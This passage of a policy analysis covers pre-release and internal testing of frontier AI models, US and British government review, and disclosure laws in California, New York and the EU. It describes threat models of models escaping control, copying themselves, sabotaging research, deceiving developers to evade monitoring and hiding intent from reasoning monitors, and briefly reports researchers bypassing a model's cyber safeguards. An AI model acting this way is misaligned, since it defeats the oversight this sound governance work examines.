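Developers have several reasons to keep testing periods short. Each additional person with access could leak the model's abilities or release date, and a version without safeguards is valuable to hackers and spies. The Code directs developers to protect against the security risks of deeper access. Working with outsiders also takes up engineers' time. Anthropic has said that an early collaboration with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff. A company that delays release by three more weeks may also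 lose customers to a faster rival.

Security is a good reason to limit how many people have access, but a weaker one for limiting how long they have it. A tester with secure computers and a confidentiality agreement is not much more likely to leak in the fourth week than in the first. Developers can also reduce the engineering work by reusing the same connections and questionnaires for each model.

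Developers can also point out that testing continues after release, when outsiders have more time and can study the final product. For example, Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage on 10 February, five days after releasing the model. METR (2026) published its review of that report on 12 March, after Anthropic had given METR a revised version. Such work can correct the public record, but it comes too late if someone has already used the model to cause serious harm.

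Testing just before release is also late for the two dangers that METR assesses, because a model could greatly speed up AI research, or escape and sustain itself, while only its developer has access to it. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore also tried to forecast the next six months. It assumed that OpenAI might already have had a similarly capable model in internal use for 60 days, then extended the fastest plausible trend to April 2026. The forecast time horizon was at most about 13 and a half hours, which METR judged too low for either danger.

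Such a forecast can save time when the next model arrives, because testers need only check whether the model is still on the expected trend. But METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or a large increase in computing power could break the trend. Testers would then unexpectedly need more time than usual. By June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so far apart that they could barely show whether the trend was continuing.

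METR now proposes to study developers' internal work directly. It would examine incidents involving internal models, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, and whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. It would also measure how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. METR studied the last of these questions at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. That period included 55 weekdays, almost three times the Code's figure.

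Regular inspections like this would let testers prepare new tasks and check a developer's assurances well before a launch. Each new model would still need its own test, because it may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. But testers who already knew the company and its systems could spend a short period before release looking for those abilities.

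## Early government access in the United States and Britain

Private testers such as METR see a model before release only if its developer agrees. At first, the same was true of government testers in the United States and Britain. In 2026 US officials began to get access before other outsiders, and that June they showed they could also take a model off the market.

### CAISI's testing agreements

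The US government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for a week before its release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

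OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promising access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions without safeguards, according to Geo.tv's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

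CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after the administration pushed out his predecessor, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had held the job for four days.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3, on new models, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. NIST has only a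 consulting role.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission to develop or release a model.

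Some press accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), count the 30 days back from public release. The order counts back from the limited release, which can come much earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so under the order government access could have started on 8 March, 12 days after internal use began. Counting from public release would have given officials no start date, because Anthropic had decided against a public release.

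Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. The full period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, about as many as the EU's Code of Practice suggests for testing alone. Officials would therefore have to prepare most of their response between the limited release and the public one, if the developer left any time between them.

The order does not limit how long a developer can use a model internally before the government sees it. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, though CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards protection from attacks. It adds that the voluntary review could leave gaps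 if major developers declined to take part or if it was too short to find the risks.

### The restricted releases of June 2026

The government restricted two developers' models before the framework existed. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

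Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could perform the same tasks and that defenders routinely did them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to the controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the danger justified the order.

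Mythos 5 became available again only to US organisations that the government had approved. Fable 5 was still unavailable when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

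OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, after telling the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He wrote in a memo that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement, Axios reported. OpenAI's executives pointed out in a briefing that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

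Both restrictions ended within three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted its controls and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. The administration then cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

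The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these cases made the new system "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost its best products, knowing that the same could happen to it. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But it distrusts this administration, which was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

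That argument is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI, though "licensing" makes the system sound more settled than it was that summer. An applicant for a licence can read its conditions and try to meet them, but OpenAI had only a request. The clause against licensing also gives developers little protection, because it restricts only what officials may do under that section of the order, and the export controls rested on other powers.

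Unlike METR, the US government can sometimes postpone a release, but export controls are an awkward way to do it. They made Fable 5 unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A company that had verified every customer's nationality could have kept selling to Americans, but would have lost its foreign users and the work of its foreign engineers.

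The Atlantic Council recommends that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a ban. Any tester with enforcement powers faces this problem, and the council says a company's voluntary disclosures should not determine whether its model is reviewed.

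### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that officials had completed the framework by the order's deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it.

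The public knows about its contents mostly from unnamed people who heard about the meetings. The second column of the table below draws on the order, and the third draws on Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

| Question | Order of 2 June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
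| Are open-weight models covered? | Not mentioned | No |
| Which version does the government get? | Not specified | One as close to release as possible |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several agencies |
| Can the developer's staff use it during the review? | Not mentioned | Access is limited and logged, in a high-security environment |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | Unknown |

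The limit on staff access could matter a great deal, because it would let an outside review interrupt a developer's exclusive use of its own model, which is rare. Nolan takes the limit to mean that employees could not freely use the model while the government examined it. Staff would then have had 12 days of ordinary use of Mythos Preview, followed by up to 30 days of restricted use. But the reports do not explain how strict the limit is. It may keep the model away from most staff, or only require a record of who used it.

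Asking for a nearly finished model also has drawbacks. By then, the developer's staff may have used earlier versions for weeks, and little time remains to change the model.

Leaving out open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. Officials in Washington worry about strong open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and nobody can recall these models after release. A voluntary American review would probably have attracted few Chinese developers anyway. American companies that release open-weight models avoid the delay of a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Semafor also reported a concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

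On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included groups that often disagree about regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity, which favours free markets, and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some passages might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure of the review. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

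The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed an open-records request for the text on 7 August and sued at the start of September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The request also sought the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

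The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged communications within the government, such as internal deliberations. The third does not fit well, because the document was a finished framework that officials had already discussed at a meeting with many companies.

On 9 October, a new White House task force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Officials could learn from these reports about problems that arise during internal use, which a review shortly before release might miss.

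### Who chooses the trusted partners

Before the summer, developers chose their own early partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported that both companies' partner lists would need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and said participation was voluntary.

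Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense. The order provides for joint selection, and a company that wants good relations with the government is unlikely to include a partner that officials have rejected. A rejected applicant may then be unable to find out whether the company or the government made the decision.

There are good reasons to involve officials, because a developer may know little about which water utility or bank is most exposed to attack, or which applicant has links to a hostile state. It may also favour its best customers. But officials can have favourites too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart before an election. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out, so the rules for choosing partners matter.

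The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network could then judge whether it qualified and apply, even without contacts at Anthropic or in Washington. NIST could publish such criteria without revealing how well any model can hack.

### Britain's place in the queue

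Britain's AI Security Institute began testing American models before release soon after it was created in 2023, under voluntary arrangements with developers. In July 2026 it was still running cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

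A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it expected to go first "because they’re American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had offered only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the government to add foreign partners quickly. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three models launched on 22 September (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). Kelly says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. METR, a private American organisation, did evaluate Opus 5.5 that month. OpenAI's response is less clear because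 the company declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give the institute early access without objection from the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The decision restored only the earlier arrangement, in which the institute can test a model if the company agrees, and the White House could presumably make the same request again.

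Even a short wait could use up most of the institute's time. If the British testers had to wait until US agencies had used their full 30 days, they would get the model on the day of its limited release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its limited release, so an eight-day test, like the institute's test of Claude Opus 4.5, would have left the company five days to make changes before the public release. Running the US and British tests at the same time would avoid the delay, but more people would then have the model before the US government had secured its own systems.

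The public would also lose information if Britain's testers fell behind. The institute publishes some of its findings, and those on Claude Opus 5 added caveats to Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skills. The NSA's tests are classified, and the order provides for sharing results only with developers and researchers, "as appropriate". The Wall Street Journal's sources said some officials thought the order duplicated CAISI's work by giving it to a new group. Gizmodo, citing the Journal, said it was now uncertain whether CAISI could share its findings publicly.

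### Who has gained and who has fallen behind

US officials have gained the most. They can now see some models weeks before the limited release, and the June cases give developers a strong reason to cooperate. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the framework was finished. Approved American companies also benefit because they get strong models before the public and foreign competitors do.

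The direct effect on the public has been modest so far. People went 19 days without Fable 5 and waited an extra 13 days for GPT-5.6. Mythos 5 is a bigger loss in principle, but Anthropic had always intended to restrict it. Foreign governments have more reason to worry. In August it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners, and the September request showed that even a close ally with its own experienced testers could lose its place at short notice. War on the Rocks published a warning that unpredictable American restrictions could push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. There is little evidence yet that this has happened, but a foreign hospital that lost Fable 5 overnight in June might reasonably want a second supplier.

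Small American developers are behind in a different way. Their models may not need a review, but the developers don't know which capabilities would trigger one or how long it might delay a product launch. Companies that attended the August meeting can plan for a review and the delay.

### Secrecy and its critics

The White House has not publicly explained why it keeps the framework secret, so most of the arguments for secrecy have to come from its supporters. Their case is strongest for the tests. If developers knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA used, they could train a model to stay just under the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks American officials fear most. A list of partners would also show thieves where to look for an unreleased model. The risk of theft is real. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's institute, told the Guardian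 that the developers themselves lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

However, the Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could themselves become a target.

Adam Conner complains in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent. Still, the question about foreign governments had practical importance. He published the Lawfare article two days after the Telegraph reported the White House's reversal on Britain, and British officials still had no public text showing what they could expect next time.

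Security concerns do not justify leaving these questions unanswered. An applicant can know the deadline for a review, the grounds for refusing a partner and the procedure for an appeal without learning how to attack a power station. Even the framework's critics mostly accept classified tests. The Atlantic Council, for example, would let some technical details stay secret but wants the criteria for restrictions published.

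The Federation of American Scientists objects that, in the secret tests, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and one set too low would delay harmless models. The federation suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, because their staff already do classified work and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

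This would keep the tests secret while letting someone outside the NSA look for errors in them. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centres could save time by checking the tests between launches, so that only disputed results took up part of a model's 30 days.

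## What disclosure laws say about models used only inside the company

Tests and reviews shortly before release can help prevent harms that require public access to a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that other dangers start much earlier. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has it, whereas a car mostly endangers people once customers drive it, so crash-testing it before sale is early enough.

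Thieves could steal the model and use it to do harm, and employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue unintended goals, perhaps even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent misuse or misbehaviour during internal use, and does little about theft. A company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but thieves can still steal the parameters as long as the company stores them.

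METR still wants developers to test models before release, but it also wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, protect the parameters, monitor what staff and AI agents do with the model, and explain publicly how they make these decisions. It points out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

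The argument about misbehaviour has since gained support from Mythos Preview, whose most worrying incidents Anthropic found by monitoring internal use. Theft is less specific to the period before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than one already on sale, and possibly harder. Still, a legal duty that starts at release misses much of what worries METR. Laws in California, New York and the European Union each impose some duties before release.

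### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a company can fall under the law before it has a working model. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are covered companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

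A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover internal use, the security of unreleased parameters, and how the company reviews the risks when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

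The company chooses its own methods. A California State Assembly committee's analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

When the company "deploys" a model, it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving METR a checkpoint to test would therefore not count, but Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview would, even though the public could not use the model. The report must include the release date, but it doesn't have to include the date when internal use began.

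Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need can see these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a company's strongest unreleased model, and under this rule the company would not have to report it until the theft killed or injured someone. Developers must report some kinds of deception even if nobody is hurt. Deception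 counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

From 2027 the office will produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, but the law does not require it to include anything from the summaries on internal use.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The penalty also applies when a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. If a company commits in its framework to a risk review before staff widely use a new model, it breaks the law by skipping the review, even if no one outside the company gets access to the model.

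### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text, copies most of California's definitions and duties, including the confidential summaries every three months. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates such a model. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. The company must renew it every two years and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

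New York also gives officials more control over reporting than California does. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set its own schedule. New York's office can share the summaries on internal use with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees. The New York office can also write rules that require more reporting or publication, so it could ask for a list of internal models without a new law.

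New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But Kwon and Casper point out that the act lacks California's protections for employees who report dangers, and those employees may be the only people who know that a summary is wrong.

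### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Officials may therefore hear about a model before staff can use it. But the FAQ also says this duty covers models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that planned to use a model only internally might argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

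Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Officials therefore get the best account of internal use when the company's period of exclusive use is ending. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training data.

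Signatories must also protect models from insiders and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to Kwon and Casper, these incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company never releases the model, so companies could have to report in Europe the theft that California's incident rule leaves out. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

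| Event | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large developers publish a framework | Same, plus a disclosure statement before developing a model | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching or expecting 10^25 operations |
| Internal use | Confidential summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | No separate duty; the other duties may apply if internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
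| First use by outside customers or partners | Public transparency report by that day | Same | Model Report to the AI Office, under the Code |
| Serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, under the Code |

None of these laws requires a company to announce publicly that its staff have started using a new model.

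### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in rules like these. It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use, companies assess their systems at fixed points even though the systems keep changing, and regulators depend on what companies tell them.

One criticism of the California and New York laws is that they don't define "extensive" internal use, so a company could say that a few hundred employees trying out a model were still only developing it. This gap has a limited effect because "extensively" appears only in the rule about what a framework must describe, while the duty to send summaries covers all internal use. A bigger weakness is that developers must summarise "any assessment" of the risk, but neither law specifies when they must carry one out. That depends on the framework, which the company writes itself.

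The revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded company could train a very powerful model, use it only for its own research, and sell nothing for years. With revenue below $500 million, it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries in either state, even though it would be keeping its model more private than any of its rivals.

The EU's AI Act applies regardless of a company's revenue, but its scope is harder to work out. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its "own use", but it covers general-purpose models only once the company places them on the market. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that a model used only inside the company can meet that condition. Staff seldom use the model on its own, but as part of a system, such as a coding agent, that also includes tools and access to the company's computers. Under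 Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Yet the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission treats internal use as covered if it is essential to providing a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a product on sale would seem to meet that test. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

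Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" them and began using them. A developer could claim that a model its staff use to design the next model fits this description. Pistillo argues that it does not, because the Act separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which it covers once a company puts the system into service.

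The Act defines neither term, so he borrows from EU chemicals law, which makes the same distinction. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work to develop a product or scale up production is classed separately. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not a system that helps build the company's next commercial model.

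The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question. Pistillo acknowledges that EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a company's lawyers would presumably prefer that comparison. Still, the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption hard to claim for a general-purpose model that staff also use for ordinary programming, or that the company later sells.

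Another exemption, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research interprets that period as the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the exemption ends when staff move from testing the model to using it for real work, but someone still has to decide when that happens.

Pistillo argues that the Act could apply to an internal system at a developer based outside the EU if staff in the EU used the system or its output. A company that kept both kinds of use outside the EU would have a better case that the Act doesn't apply.

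### One-time checks on changing systems

A company has less reason to keep an internal model stable than one it sells to customers, who want a product that works the same way every day. It can therefore retrain the internal model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or make several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

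Quarterly reports are also too infrequent to cover a period like the 42 days before Mythos Preview's limited release. If a developer had sent California a summary on 20 February, four days before first using such a model internally, the next one would have been due around 20 May. That is about six weeks after the release, so officials could have learned about the model from the news.

The Code of Practice handles changes to a model better because certain events require an update, such as access to new tools or a large increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their earlier case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. But the company judges whether that has happened, and it can treat each small change as immaterial. The American laws also let the developer decide when a modified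 model needs a new transparency report.

### Dependence on what companies report

Neither state's law requires developers to hand over the evidence behind their summaries or provides for an independent check. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and parameters. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that the bill's ban on releasing models that break the rules could not affect a model that was never released.

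Officials hardly need a register to know that OpenAI and Anthropic are large developers. They are much less likely to know about a particular model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and New York does not require developers to name individual models in their disclosure statements.

The bans on false statements give companies a reason to be accurate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, and that written reports give regulators a record to use if a claim later turns out to be wrong. This is a fair point about deliberate lies, but a company can also be mistaken about its own safeguards. When David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, he found several new vulnerabilities, which a summary based on what Anthropic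 knew beforehand could not have included.

### What developers have published

Outsiders cannot read the summaries that developers have sent to California, so they have to rely on what companies publish, much of which lacks detail. Anthropic reported that it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before releasing it, and that staff used snapshots of Opus 4.6 more and more widely during the later stages of training. Readers can tell from these statements that there was a period of exclusive use, but not how long it lasted.

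Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview are much more useful. They give a starting date, describe incidents and report that staff estimated an average fourfold increase in productivity. They also describe a training mistake that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Anthropic accidentally trained the model on the content of the model's written reasoning, and could not tell how much this had affected the way it reasons. This matters because monitors read the reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model may learn to leave those signs out. Delaney and colleagues count at least two such accidents, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

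OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment, which teams handle problems, and how employees can raise concerns. It also disclosed that researchers used its Codex tool to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Outsiders learn more from these disclosures about OpenAI's procedures than about any particular unreleased model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, may be the best public evidence because it compares companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest internal models. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment of its kind. In February and March, the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to a passage that Pistillo quotes. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and a later assessment would need their agreement again.

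These publications contain more than the state laws require companies to make public. Anthropic could have mentioned Model 2 only in a confidential summary to California. Public versions can also be less informative than private ones, so officials who can read only the published text may miss something important. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less informative about the speed of the company's research than the private version.

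### Reporting according to risk

Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard that companies could use for all three legal regimes. It covers any internal system that is riskier than anything the developer has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained with a new method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. An internal version of a public model with its safety filters removed would therefore qualify.

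The company has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its internal use is acceptably safe. It considers misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders separately, assessing in each case whether the model or the employee has the means and motive to cause serious harm, and the opportunity to do so unnoticed.

Evidence about a model's means could include the share of programming tasks it can do in the company's own code, or how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. For motive, testers can put the model in situations where it seems able to misbehave unobserved. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well monitoring works. According to the guide, arguments based on a lack of means will probably weaken as models improve, and evidence about motive will probably matter most eventually. But motive is also the hardest of the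 three to measure, because a model may behave well only during tests.

If a new model or a serious incident undermines the safety case, the company has 14 days to update regulators. Otherwise it reports every three months. For Mythos Preview, a report would have been due by about 10 March, four weeks before the limited release. A 14-day deadline is still too late to prevent harm on the first day of use, but it is much better than a fixed three-month schedule.

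The guide would keep the part about insiders in a confidential annex, because a description of access controls and staff vetting could help a dishonest employee get around them. It also warns companies to consider what a misbehaving AI system could learn from a published report. These are good reasons to withhold details from the public, but not from a regulator that can store them securely.

### Four kinds of information

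Charnock and colleagues base their scheme on what a model does inside the company. It covers any model that carries out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the developer's main systems, even if customers can also use it. They sort the information developers could disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and consider the drawbacks of disclosing each kind.

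Capability reports would compare internal models with public ones and give the share of computing power that internal models use. This would help outsiders judge the pace of progress, but competitors could also learn about a new model long before its release or respond by putting more computing power into their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough or delayed figures and giving exact ones to regulators, or to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

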